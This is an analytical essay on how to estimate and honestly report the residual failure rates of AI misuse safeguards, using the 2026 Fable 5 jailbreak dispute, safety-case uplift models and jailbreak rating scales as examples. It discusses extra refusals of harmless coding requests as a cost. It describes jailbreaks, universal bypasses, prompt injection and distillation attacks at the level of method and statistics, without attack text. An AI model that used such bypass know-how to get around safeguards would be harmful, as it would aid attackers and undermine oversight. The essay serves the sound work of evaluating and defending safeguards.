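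Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026. Two days later, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*, Amazon told senior US officials that its researchers had obtained restricted information related to cyberattacks. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

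Amazon has said little in public about the test. Its spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Most of what is known comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request (Fortune, 2026). The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 identified a number of these flaws and wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit one of them.

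Talks between Anthropic and the government followed. On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier trained to block the technique in Amazon's report.

Amazon's finding of a bypass within two days is consistent with the pre-launch tests, in which testers found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours. Nobody has shown that Amazon's bypass was universal, and Anthropic had said at launch that it expected jailbreaks to turn up.

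### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic maintains that the bypass was narrow and gave nobody any special capability. It repeated the exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all of them could produce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The company describes the behaviour as routine defensive work that its safeguards block only as a precaution. Moussouris also urged the government to lift the controls, arguing that defence improves when defenders can find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster.

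Officials saw more danger in the jailbreak. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government claimed that getting around Fable 5's guardrails gave the model "Mythos-level capabilities". *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive had dismissed the jailbreak as a minor risk and refused to fix it.

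The government has not published evidence that the bypass exposed anything unique, but there is a reasonable argument for acting without it. On 12 June nobody could be sure how far the technique extended, and a suspension can be reversed, unlike a serious cyberattack. If there was a 1% chance that the technique gave access to the model's most dangerous abilities, a suspension was worthwhile provided that the resulting harm would have been more than 100 times the harm done by suspending the model.

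The 1% probability is difficult to establish. Practically every system has narrow bypasses, including those with no deeper weakness, so finding one should change that probability only slightly. Anthropic said that recalling models on this basis would halt nearly all new releases. AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak seems a better reason for concern than Amazon's report, but Anthropic had disclosed that progress at launch and released the model anyway. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

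Whether the jailbreak was real doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have taken the model down when the government asked. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, concluded that there had been no real jailbreak but still thought Anthropic should have complied. On the public evidence, Anthropic's account of this bypass is the more convincing one, but it rests mainly on the company's own tests and on an expert the company chose. Anthropic also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That support is more independent, but it concerns the safeguards as a whole.

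Semafor also reported a claim of real misuse. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, a source said officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Semafor could not establish how the White House had learned of this or how the group had gained access, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it. Outsiders have almost no way to settle such a dispute, because the company holds the relevant logs and the government holds any intelligence.

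### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may provide information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. This is good evidence that the company fixed the problem it set out to fix. It doesn't show that the residual failure rate across all attacks is 1%, because Anthropic trained the classifier on that technique and attackers may use others.

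In a hypothetical example, 90% of attempts use a known technique that always works, and 10% use an unknown one that works half the time. The developer then blocks the known technique 99% of the time.

| | Attempts using the known technique | Attempts using the unknown technique | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 90% | 10% | 95% |
| After the fix, same habits | 90% | 10% | 5.9% |
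| After the fix, everyone switches | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The 99% figure is correct in both of the last two rows, although the success rate is more than eight times higher in one than in the other. A developer could get closer to the relevant number by training the classifier on some techniques and testing it on others, though this would still cover only known techniques.

Anthropic admits that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. At launch, the company said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users were complaining about the safeguards before the suspension.

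If Anthropic is right about the bypass, these extra refusals prevent very little harm. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities, so an attacker would probably get much the same help. Honest programmers also lose access to the better model. The new classifier makes more sense if the technique might have led to something worse on Fable 5, as the government feared.

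### Estimating missed harm from traffic

The developer of a deployed system can estimate how much harm its safeguards missed by reviewing a random sample of past exchanges. It can draw this sample from a complete list of those exchanges, which red teamers don't have.

Suppose that ten million exchanges pass through the safeguards in a month without a flag. The developer draws 10,000 of them at random, and experts read them all and find nothing harmful. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Applied to the whole month, that is:

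0.0003 × 10,000,000 = 3,000 harmful exchanges.

A sample with no harmful answers is consistent with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 missed harmful answers. This bound holds even if a few accounts produced all of them, because the developer chose the sample at random. That is an advantage over attack tests, in which similar attempts reduce the effective sample size.

The sample also leaves the miss rate very uncertain. If reviewers had confirmed 1,000 harmful exchanges among those the system flagged, the safeguards might have caught anywhere from a quarter (1,000 out of 4,000) to all of the harmful exchanges that month.

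Reading more exchanges helps, but slowly. To reduce the bound from 3,000 to 30, reviewers would have to read a million exchanges and find nothing. At a minute each, that is over 16,000 hours of work. A language model could do most of the reading, but any reviewer, human or not, will overlook some harmful exchanges. If *N* is the number of unflagged exchanges, *n* the number sampled and *s* the share of harmful exchanges that the reviewer recognises, the bound after a clean sample becomes approximately:

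3*N* / (*ns*).

If a reviewer recognises only half of the harmful exchanges, the bound doubles to 6,000. The developer can estimate *s* by secretly mixing known harmful exchanges into the sample, though these may be easier to recognise than the ones that got past the safeguards.

#### Sampling more heavily at high scores

Every exchange has a classifier score, and exchanges scoring just below the operating threshold are more likely to be harmful than those scoring near zero. The developer can therefore use stratified sampling, reading a larger share of the high-scoring exchanges and correcting for the uneven sampling afterwards. The next table compares this with a simple random sample. The numbers of harmful exchanges in it are invented, and the developer would not know them in practice.

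| Classifier score | Unflagged exchanges | Harmful ones among them | Simple random sample: read | Harmful ones expected | Stratified sample: read | Harmful ones expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.2 | 5,000 | 10 |
| Middle | 900,000 | 90 | 900 | 0.09 | 3,000 | 0.3 |
| Low | 9,000,000 | 90 | 9,000 | 0.09 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 380 | 10,000 | 0.38 | 10,000 | about 10 |

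The simple random sample would contain no harmful exchanges about 68% of the time, while the stratified sample would usually contain several. Reviewers read one in 20 exchanges in the top band, so each harmful exchange they find there counts as 20 in the estimate. If they find ten, the estimate for that band is 200 harmful exchanges, with a 95% interval from about 96 to 368.

The drawback is a looser upper bound for the bottom band. The developer read only 2,000 of that band's nine million exchanges and found none harmful, so the upper bound is 3/2,000 of nine million, or 13,500 harmful exchanges. A simple random sample would have given a bound of 3,000. Stratified sampling therefore works well for measuring near misses but poorly for ruling out failures that the classifier scored as harmless.

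A successful jailbreak often works by getting a low score from the detector. If an attacker has learned to disguise a request, the resulting exchange will be in the bottom band, among nine million exchanges about topics such as recipes and spreadsheets. To find such cases, the developer needs a signal other than that score. It could read more exchanges from previously flagged accounts, or use a second detector that tends to make different mistakes. It should still read a fair number of low-scoring exchanges at random, in case both signals fail.

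Reviewers who read single exchanges will also miss the problem that Glukhov and colleagues described, in which a user collects harmless pieces of information and combines them into something harmful. Reviewers would have a better chance of noticing this if they sampled whole accounts and read every request made from each one, but each sample would take much more work to review.

#### How long the records last

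None of this is possible if the developer has deleted the traffic. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers. It says it will use the data only for safety, log every time a person looks at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

Retention also lets a developer search stored traffic for earlier uses of a reported jailbreak and count how many succeeded before anyone knew about the problem. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after it had been available for only three days, so a search at that point could have covered all of its public use. With 30-day retention, if a jailbreak comes to light 45 days after its first use, most of the evidence from the first 15 days is gone. Keeping records for longer would preserve more evidence but expose more private conversations, and Anthropic says that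 even 30 days has caused real difficulties with customers.

### What published misuse reports can establish

Developers also publish accounts of misuse they have caught. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a scheme to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November 2025 it described a campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used the same tool against roughly 30 targets and broken into a few of them. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of accounts since February 2024.

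These reports prove that safeguards fail in practice and that some failures have victims. They also show what real attackers want and how much effort they make, which helps analysts build a threat model. But they give only a minimum number of cases. Forty detected cases could mean 50 in total if the developer catches 80% of them, or 1,000 if it catches 4%. The reports also rarely include the number of attempts that the safeguards stopped, so readers usually can't calculate a failure rate.

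Trends are just as hard to interpret. If a company reports 40 cases of misuse one year and 80 the next, misuse may have doubled. But there may also have been 200 cases in both years, with the company's detection rate having improved from 20% to 40%.

The detected cases of misuse are probably not typical. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by collecting its answers, a practice called distillation. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with the model. An operation of this size leaves patterns that a developer can search for, but one careful person who needs fifty answers might leave none. Cyberattacks also have victims who may notice and investigate, whereas someone preparing a biological weapon might do nothing visible for years. The absence of known cases is therefore weaker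 evidence of safety in biology than in cybersecurity.

A developer could estimate the hidden cases by comparing two ways of finding them. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. Suppose that monitoring identifies 60 abusive accounts, tips from outside investigators identify 20, and 15 accounts are on both lists. Monitoring caught 15 of the 20 that investigators found, or 75%. If it also caught 75% of all abusive accounts, the total is:

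60 × 20 / 15 = 80.

Together the two lists contain 65 accounts, so about 15 of the estimated 80 would remain undetected. The estimate assumes that the two methods find cases independently. If both tend to catch careless users and miss careful ones, their misses will be correlated, like those of safeguard layers that fail together, and the true total will be higher than 80.

### How estimates go out of date

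A test measures one version of a system against the attacks available at the time. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic withdrew one set of restrictions on Fable 5 the day after launch. Anthropic then introduced a new cybersecurity classifier on 1 July and loosened the biology safeguards in August. It now offers a later model in the same series (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). The thousands of hours of testing before June covered a combination of model and safeguards that Anthropic has since replaced, though the results are still some evidence about its successors.

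An estimate can also become outdated when the system has not changed. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published the results of the bounty, in which about 198,000 queries had produced no universal jailbreak. A month later AISI announced its automated technique, and CNAS argues that these new attacks have made jailbreaks easier to find once more. The bounty's count was still accurate, but it came from attackers who did not have the new technique.

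The users also change. Suppose a stack of safeguards misses 1% of harmful requests. If it receives 1,000 of them a month, ten succeed. If news of the model's abilities attracts more attackers and the number rises to 5,000, fifty succeed, although the safeguards are no worse. Lower prices have a similar effect. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token than Fable 5.1, which makes automated searches for jailbreaks cheaper to run.

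If there is a 10% chance each month that an update or a new attack greatly increases the failure rate, the chance of this happening at least once in six months is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Regression tests will not show whether attackers have found a new method, so the developer also has to pay people to keep looking for one.

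## From a failure rate to an estimate of risk

To turn a residual failure rate into an estimate of risk, an analyst also has to estimate how many people attack, how much the model helps those who get through, how many of them would have succeeded without it, and how much damage they cause. The table gives an example calculation with invented numbers.

| Link in the chain | Assumption | Result for one year |
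|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try to misuse the model | 2,000 | 2,000 attackers |
| Find a working bypass within their budget | 5% | 100 attackers |
| Cause harm with the capability that remains after the bypass | 2% | 2 events |
| Could not have done so without the model | half | 1 event |

The last two rows together mean that 1% of those who get through cause harm they otherwise could not have caused, or one extra event a year. Multiplying this rate by the average damage per event gives the expected harm per year.

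The number of attackers is usually the hardest input to estimate. If it could be anywhere from 200 to 20,000, the estimated risk ranges from 0.1 to 10 events a year. By comparison, halving the failure rate from 5% to 2.5% only lowers the central estimate from 1 to 0.5. Even a very precise red-team result therefore leaves the level of risk almost as uncertain as before. It can still support a claim about relative risk, because halving the failure rate halves the risk however many attackers there are.

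Uncertainty about the other links widens the range further. If an analyst is unsure of each of three links by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 54 in either direction (10 to the power √3). This is less than the factor of 1,000 obtained by multiplying the three uncertainties together, because some of the errors will probably cancel.

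### Budgets and alternatives

The 5% is a share of attackers, but red teams usually report a share of attempts or the cost of finding a jailbreak. An attacker's budget connects these figures. If a universal jailbreak costs *c* to find on average by random search, an attacker who spends *B* has a chance of about 1 − e^(−*B*/*c*) of finding at least one. At the costs on FAR.AI's leaderboard, an attacker who spends $500 on random search would almost certainly succeed against Grok 4.5 and would have about an 83% chance against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same attacker's chance against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would be below 4%.

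An attacker who can choose between models will probably start with the one whose safeguards are easiest to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", which is right if the least protected model is capable enough for the attacker's purpose. If it is, better safeguards on a competing model reduce the risk from that model but hardly change the total risk, because they mostly send attackers elsewhere.

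An average success rate can also hide large differences between attackers. Suppose 1,900 of the 2,000 attackers are casual and 1% of them succeed, while the other 100 are determined and 81% of them succeed. The overall rate is still 5%. A fix that stopped every casual attacker would cut bypasses by 19% but might barely reduce the harm.

A recent government test shows how much of the risk remains to be estimated after a bypass. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, the US Government Accountability Office covertly tested four popular chatbots and reported in November 2026 that all four had produced viable attack plans. Each refused at first, but investigators bypassed its safeguards in under 12 hours. This is strong evidence that skilled investigators could bypass the versions available that spring. But an attacker with a plan must still obtain materials, avoid notice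 and carry it out, and some attackers could have written a similar plan themselves. The article similarly argues that the importance of the failure depends on the other defences behind the chatbot.

### A safety case based on attackers' time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) develops this chain in much more detail for a hypothetical developer. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that the aim is to connect safeguard measurements to decisions about releasing a model.

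The developer has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards on, adds no more than a threshold *T* of expected large-scale harm. The argument covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt means spending more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.

#### Measuring effort

Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that represents what a novice would need. Red teamers then try to get answers to these requests, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each red teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards.

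Constantly banning red teamers would interrupt their work, so the developer measures the effect of bans separately. It tells red teamers when the system would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their score. Another team estimates the size of the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team cannot try. Clymer and colleagues also want contractors to earn bonuses for breaking the safeguards and to hold no shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer the release to go ahead.

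#### Calculating uplift

The next step is an uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant adds to the existing risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, *a*, the damage from each success, *D*, and the distribution *f*(*t*) of the time attackers are willing to invest. They also estimate the probability *p*(*t*) that someone succeeds after investing time *t*, partly from tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. The risk is:

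*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* with the safeguarded assistant and again with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift. (The paper's printed formula for the case with no assistant uses the success curve for the unguarded model, which appears to be a slip.)

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay. Suppose a novice makes *Q* useful requests a day, so that *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes another *E*(*r*) days. Then:

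*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without them.

Attackers reach the same chance of success later, and some will have given up by then. In the invented example below, there are 50 attempts a year. Completing an attempt takes 90 requests at three a day. Attackers have a 20% chance of success if they finish and none if they stop earlier.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist that long | Successes a year | Uplift |
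|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.2 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 4 | 3.8 |
| Safeguards that take 60 days to evade | 90 | 5% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Safeguards that fall to one reusable jailbreak after a day | 31 | 39% | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The delay depends mostly on how the attacker's effort grows with the number of requests. If every request requires a new trick, the delay grows with the project and discourages most people. A universal jailbreak that works for all 90 requests delays the attacker only by the time it takes to find. AISI's experts needed about seven hours to break the better protected of the two systems they compared in 2025, which would add roughly a day to a month's work.

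The hypothetical developer responds to this by retraining its safeguards every 24 hours on any jailbreaks it discovers. An attacker who had to spend seven hours finding a new jailbreak each day would need 210 hours over the month, or about 26 working days. That much work would be a real deterrent, but it depends on the developer noticing each jailbreak within a day.

#### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from the developer's own risk levels. Clymer and colleagues suggest converting levels such as "high" into amounts of expected harm, then showing that safeguards reduce a dangerous model's risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards. They do not specify the amounts. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that all its member companies have published frameworks that name advanced cyber threats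 as a key risk, but that they still find it challenging to set thresholds and decide which safeguards are sufficient.

In the example, an uplift of 0.3 successes a year would be below a threshold of 0.5, so the assistant would pass. If 10% of attackers, rather than 5%, would persist for 90 days, the uplift would rise to 0.8 and the assistant would fail. The only evidence for either percentage would be a survey of experts, because nobody can run an experiment on how long would-be mass murderers persist.

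#### Watching for new jailbreaks

Red teaming continues after release. The red team searches the internet for new jailbreaks and may buy them on black markets, as a novice could. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call this period arbitrary, but they test it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to complete their projects.

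This leaves the developer about two months to discover the jailbreak before its one-month response begins. A small group that kept its method private might avoid discovery for longer. The simulation also assumes the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts. If publicity tripled the number of attempts, the eventual risk would also triple and would cross the threshold sooner.

The approach suits slow projects best. Someone with a jailbroken model might carry out a cyberattack within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. There are also many ways to cause harm through cyberattacks, which makes it hard to write a representative set of requests. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the harmful tasks that should be easiest to get past the safeguards and arguing that the others are harder.

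#### The weakest assumptions

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. It seems reasonable to assume that red teamers evade safeguards better than novices do. The assumption that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes is harder to defend. A helpful assistant might also persuade more people to try, or help them cause more damage when they succeed, yet the calculation uses the same *a* and *D* with and without it.

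They also assume that attempts are independent. A shared jailbreak would violate this assumption by helping many attackers at once. If the developer had estimated the average correctly, the expected harm would not change, but the worst years would be much worse, which matters to anyone planning for disasters.

The safety case needs a separate argument that the assistant can't raise risk above the threshold by helping anyone other than a novice, such as an expert or a state. This may be the hardest claim to support for a model with strong hacking abilities. The calculation for novices would not cover a well-funded group that could spend a year trying to break the safeguards.

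### Putting a price on failures

Businesses often want a risk estimate in money, so they can compare a safeguard's benefit with its cost. In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) built a question-answering service from a small DeepSeek-R1 model and 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. They attacked it with Garak, an automated testing tool, then added three protections one at a time.

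| Configuration | Leaks of personal data, of 50 attempts | Successful prompt injections, of 500 | Total expected loss | Loss avoided per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 50 | 500 | $313,712 | – |
| Access control | 0 | 0 | $18,966 | $9.83 |
| Redaction of personal data | 0 | 500 | $134,425 | $5.97 |
| NeMo Guardrails, an output filter | 50 | 500 | $312,256 | $0.05 |

The totals include prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's, and three other kinds of attack. For each kind, Moulton and colleagues estimated the probability of success as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of successes in *n* attempts. They then simulated 10,000 attacks, drawing a loss at random for each one that succeeded.

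The attack counts show that, for these attacks on this service, redaction stopped the leaks and the output filter, as configured, did not. The result for access control is less informative, because Moulton and colleagues simulated it by making the personal data completely inaccessible, so no attack could have leaked it. It is less obvious why removing the documents containing that data should also stop all 500 prompt injections, a result that accounts for about $53,600 of the estimated saving.

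Moulton and colleagues took their loss ranges from an IBM report on the cost of data breaches, not from the attack data. They assumed that a leak of personal data costs between $5,000 and $500,000, most often around $50,000. The average of this triangular distribution is (5,000 + 50,000 + 500,000)/3, or $185,000. Raising the maximum to $5 million would make the average about nine times as high, with no change in the test results.

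Testing with few attempts also raises the totals. With no leaks in 50 attempts, the formula still gives a success probability of 1/52, or an expected loss of about $3,600 per attack. With no leaks in 500 attempts, the expected loss would be about $370. The simulation gives $3,157 for access control and $3,685 for redaction, but both have the same probability and loss range, so the difference is only random variation.

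The biggest gap in the estimate is how often attacks happen. Each total is the expected loss from one attack of each kind, but Moulton and colleagues divide the saving by an annual cost, which they assume is $30,000 for every protection. The $9.83 return on access control therefore applies to a company that faces one attack of each kind a year. A company that faced them once every ten years would lose money on access control, because it would save only about 98 cents per dollar spent. The ranking of the three protections is more reliable than the returns, though it would also change if their real costs differed enough.

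### Rating individual jailbreaks

Rating scales don't require an estimate of the number of attackers or the cost of an attack. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* reports that the Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. Evaluators give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3.

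| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Capabilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from an expert | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
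| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope describe how serious the jailbreak is, and the other two scores describe how likely people are to find and use it. The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, but capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating. Without the ceiling, a public, automated jailbreak that worked on many tasks would score 9 out of 12 even if it gave attackers nothing new. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero can still be harmful, but ordinary usage policies and security ratings should deal with it.

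An attacker can already pay someone to flood a website with traffic, so a jailbreak that provides the same service scores zero for capability gain unless it does the job better. The baseline for this score moves as other tools improve, as it did in Anthropic's example of the Log4Shell flaw.

A moving baseline makes sense for deciding whether to suspend one model, because attackers could switch to another. It is less suitable for measuring how much capability the whole industry has given attackers. Suppose five companies release models that can all find the same serious software flaws once jailbroken. Compared with the other four models, a jailbreak of any one adds no capability, yet together the five give attackers a capability they lacked a year earlier. Evaluators could detect this gain by also scoring each jailbreak against the tools available on a fixed date.

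#### Anthropic's earlier draft

The Forum's draft closely resembles one that Anthropic published in July 2026 after the suspension of Fable 5, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's draft. Both follow the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the software industry uses to rate security flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that Anthropic was drafting its version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

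Anthropic scores the same four qualities under slightly different names and combines them into a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Otherwise the total score sets the level, which evaluators can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, or if no quick fix existed.

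Anthropic's capability score depends on whether the output would help experts and not only novices, whereas the safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes that all attackers are novices. A jailbreak that helped thousands of beginners do what any professional can already do might get a low score from Anthropic but add a lot to the risk estimated with an uplift model.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Scores on such a scale would behave roughly like logarithms, so adding them could approximate multiplying the links in a risk chain. But this would work only if a point for discoverability changed the risk by about the same factor as a point for capability gain, which nobody has shown.

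Numerical ratings can have the same problem. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI models, combines the shares of companies, models and subjects on which a jailbreak works with the quality of its answers:

score = 10 × (0.25 × companies + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × quality).

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 if it works on models from three of five companies, seven of ten models overall and two of three subjects, with 80% quality. The formula has no term for what attackers could do without the jailbreak, so a method that made every chatbot repeat freely available information could score 10.

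### Choosing between estimates and ratings

Ratings are more practical in an emergency. A security team that receives a report of a jailbreak may have only hours to respond and no idea how many people would use it. Its members can still agree that anyone could look up the jailbreak and that it works on only one task. In *Explained*, Kumari describes the Forum's aim as a common method that helps developers identify which vulnerabilities need attention. A shared scale would have been useful in the dispute over Fable 5, when the company and the government disagreed about how much a bypass mattered. They would probably still have disagreed about its capability gain.

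Ratings can't show whether releasing a model is acceptable, because they cover only jailbreaks that someone has already found. They also can't be added together, so a developer can't tell from them whether ten low-rated jailbreaks would do more harm than one high-rated jailbreak, or much less. To decide on a release, the developer needs to estimate the risk of the whole deployment and compare it with the benefits.

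The usual objection to numerical estimates is that they make guesses look like measurements. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Conservative assumptions do not fully solve the problem, because a developer that always assumes the worst will raise false alarms and restrict models that are safe enough.

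A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number, and it can still be enough to make a decision. In the example at the start of this section, the estimate ran from 0.1 to 10 events a year. That whole range is acceptable if the developer's limit is 20 events a year, and unacceptable if the limit is 0.05. With a limit of one event a year, the decision depends on the number of attackers, so the developer would learn more by studying who is trying to misuse its model than by measuring the failure rate more precisely.

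## How to report residual failures honestly

The people who decide whether a model's risk is acceptable usually haven't seen the tests. They rely on a report, and a phrase like "99.8% safe" leaves out nearly everything they need to know, including who attacked the system, how hard they tried and which safeguards were on.

AISI has published a voluntary five-step process for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It is useful mainly because the developer has to write down something at each step that others can check.

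### The five steps

A developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve. AISI suggests starting with a reworded version of the company's usage policy. For example, "Users are not allowed to carry out cyberattacks with the model" becomes "Safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks with the model." This turns a rule for users into a requirement which testing can show that the system fails, and a successful attack counts against the system. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it makes.

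Stating requirements before testing makes it harder to adjust them to fit the results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a change to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, one of the thresholds that help determine how much protection a model needs. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" threat actors. It now covers models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and Anthropic says its models don't meet it. The new threshold may be better, but readers need both versions to judge that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change in a section of its own.

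Next, the developer lists the safeguards it plans to use, including any bans and arrangements for keeping the other safeguards effective. AISI accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and don't need to be shared with everyone involved. Even a short list lets a reader notice a safeguard that nobody tested.

The developer then documents its evidence, which can come from red teaming the whole stack or single components, from fixed test sets, or from automated attacks. AISI considers it important that third parties gather some of the evidence or assess the developer's own, so a report should make clear who produced each result.

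Because safeguards can become less effective after release, AISI also asks for a plan to reassess them regularly. A good plan would have dates and triggers, such as a full test every three months and another after any change to a classifier.

Finally, the developer explains why the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. AISI recommends sharing this explanation with relevant third parties for critique and sees value in publishing a version, redacted if necessary. The five steps don't set a universal pass mark, so a developer could follow them all and still release a poorly protected model, but it would have to defend that decision in writing.

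### A template for a single test

The five steps come from *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. Its abstract describes an accompanying template for a developer's whole assessment. The template below is for one attack test.

| Field | What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Versions of the model, classifiers and fixed instructions; test dates | Crediting a new system with an old system's result |
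| Layers | Which layers were on, and how much of the traffic they cover | Mistaking one layer's failure rate for the stack's |
| Threat model | The attackers' assumed aims, skill, time and money | Applying a test of amateurs to professionals |
| Attacks and budget | Kinds of attack, whether they adapted, hours, queries and cost | Mistaking a brief search for a thorough one |
| Tester access | What testers knew, what they could see and whether bans applied | Assuming that ordinary users would do as well, or as badly |
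| Numerator and denominator | Successes and attempts as whole numbers, and what counts as an attempt | Comparing a rate per message with a rate per conversation |
| Interval | The range, the method and its assumptions | Mistaking luck for a real difference |
| Grader | The rule for success, who applied it and how often they erred | Mistaking grading errors for safeguard failures, or the reverse |
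| Abstentions | Attempts without a verdict, and the reasons | Losing failures among answers that nobody scored |
| False refusals | The share of harmless requests refused at the same threshold | Rewarding a system for refusing everything |
| Failures found and fixed | Their number and severity, and the date of each fix | Presenting a repaired system as one that never failed |
| Fresh test after fixes | Whether testers used new attacks or only repeated old ones | Mistaking a patch for general protection |

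The layers field matters even when the rest of a report is clear. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports AISI's finding that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. AISI said the models it tested lacked the public versions' guardrails. The result therefore measures what the model can do, not how often a member of the public could get it to help with an attack.

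The same field should also state coverage, because a safeguard may not apply to all use of a model. The Next Web's headline refers to 133 million chats with contractors that Anthropic ran without its bioweapon filters. Contractors may well pose less risk than anonymous users, but a failure rate measured with the filters on would not describe those chats.

A percentage without a denominator can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. Their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards. A rate of 0.2% could mean one success in 500 attempts, with a 95% interval from 0.005% to 1.1%, or 200 successes in 100,000, with an interval from 0.17% to 0.23%. The fall from 54% would be impressive in either case, but the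 model and the safeguards both changed, so the two figures can't show which change caused it.

A grader's abstentions can add more uncertainty to the failure rate than sampling error does. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce two confirmed failures, and the grader gives no verdict on another 20 answers. The true count could be from 2 to 22, or 0.2% to 2.2% of attempts, so someone should read those 20 answers.

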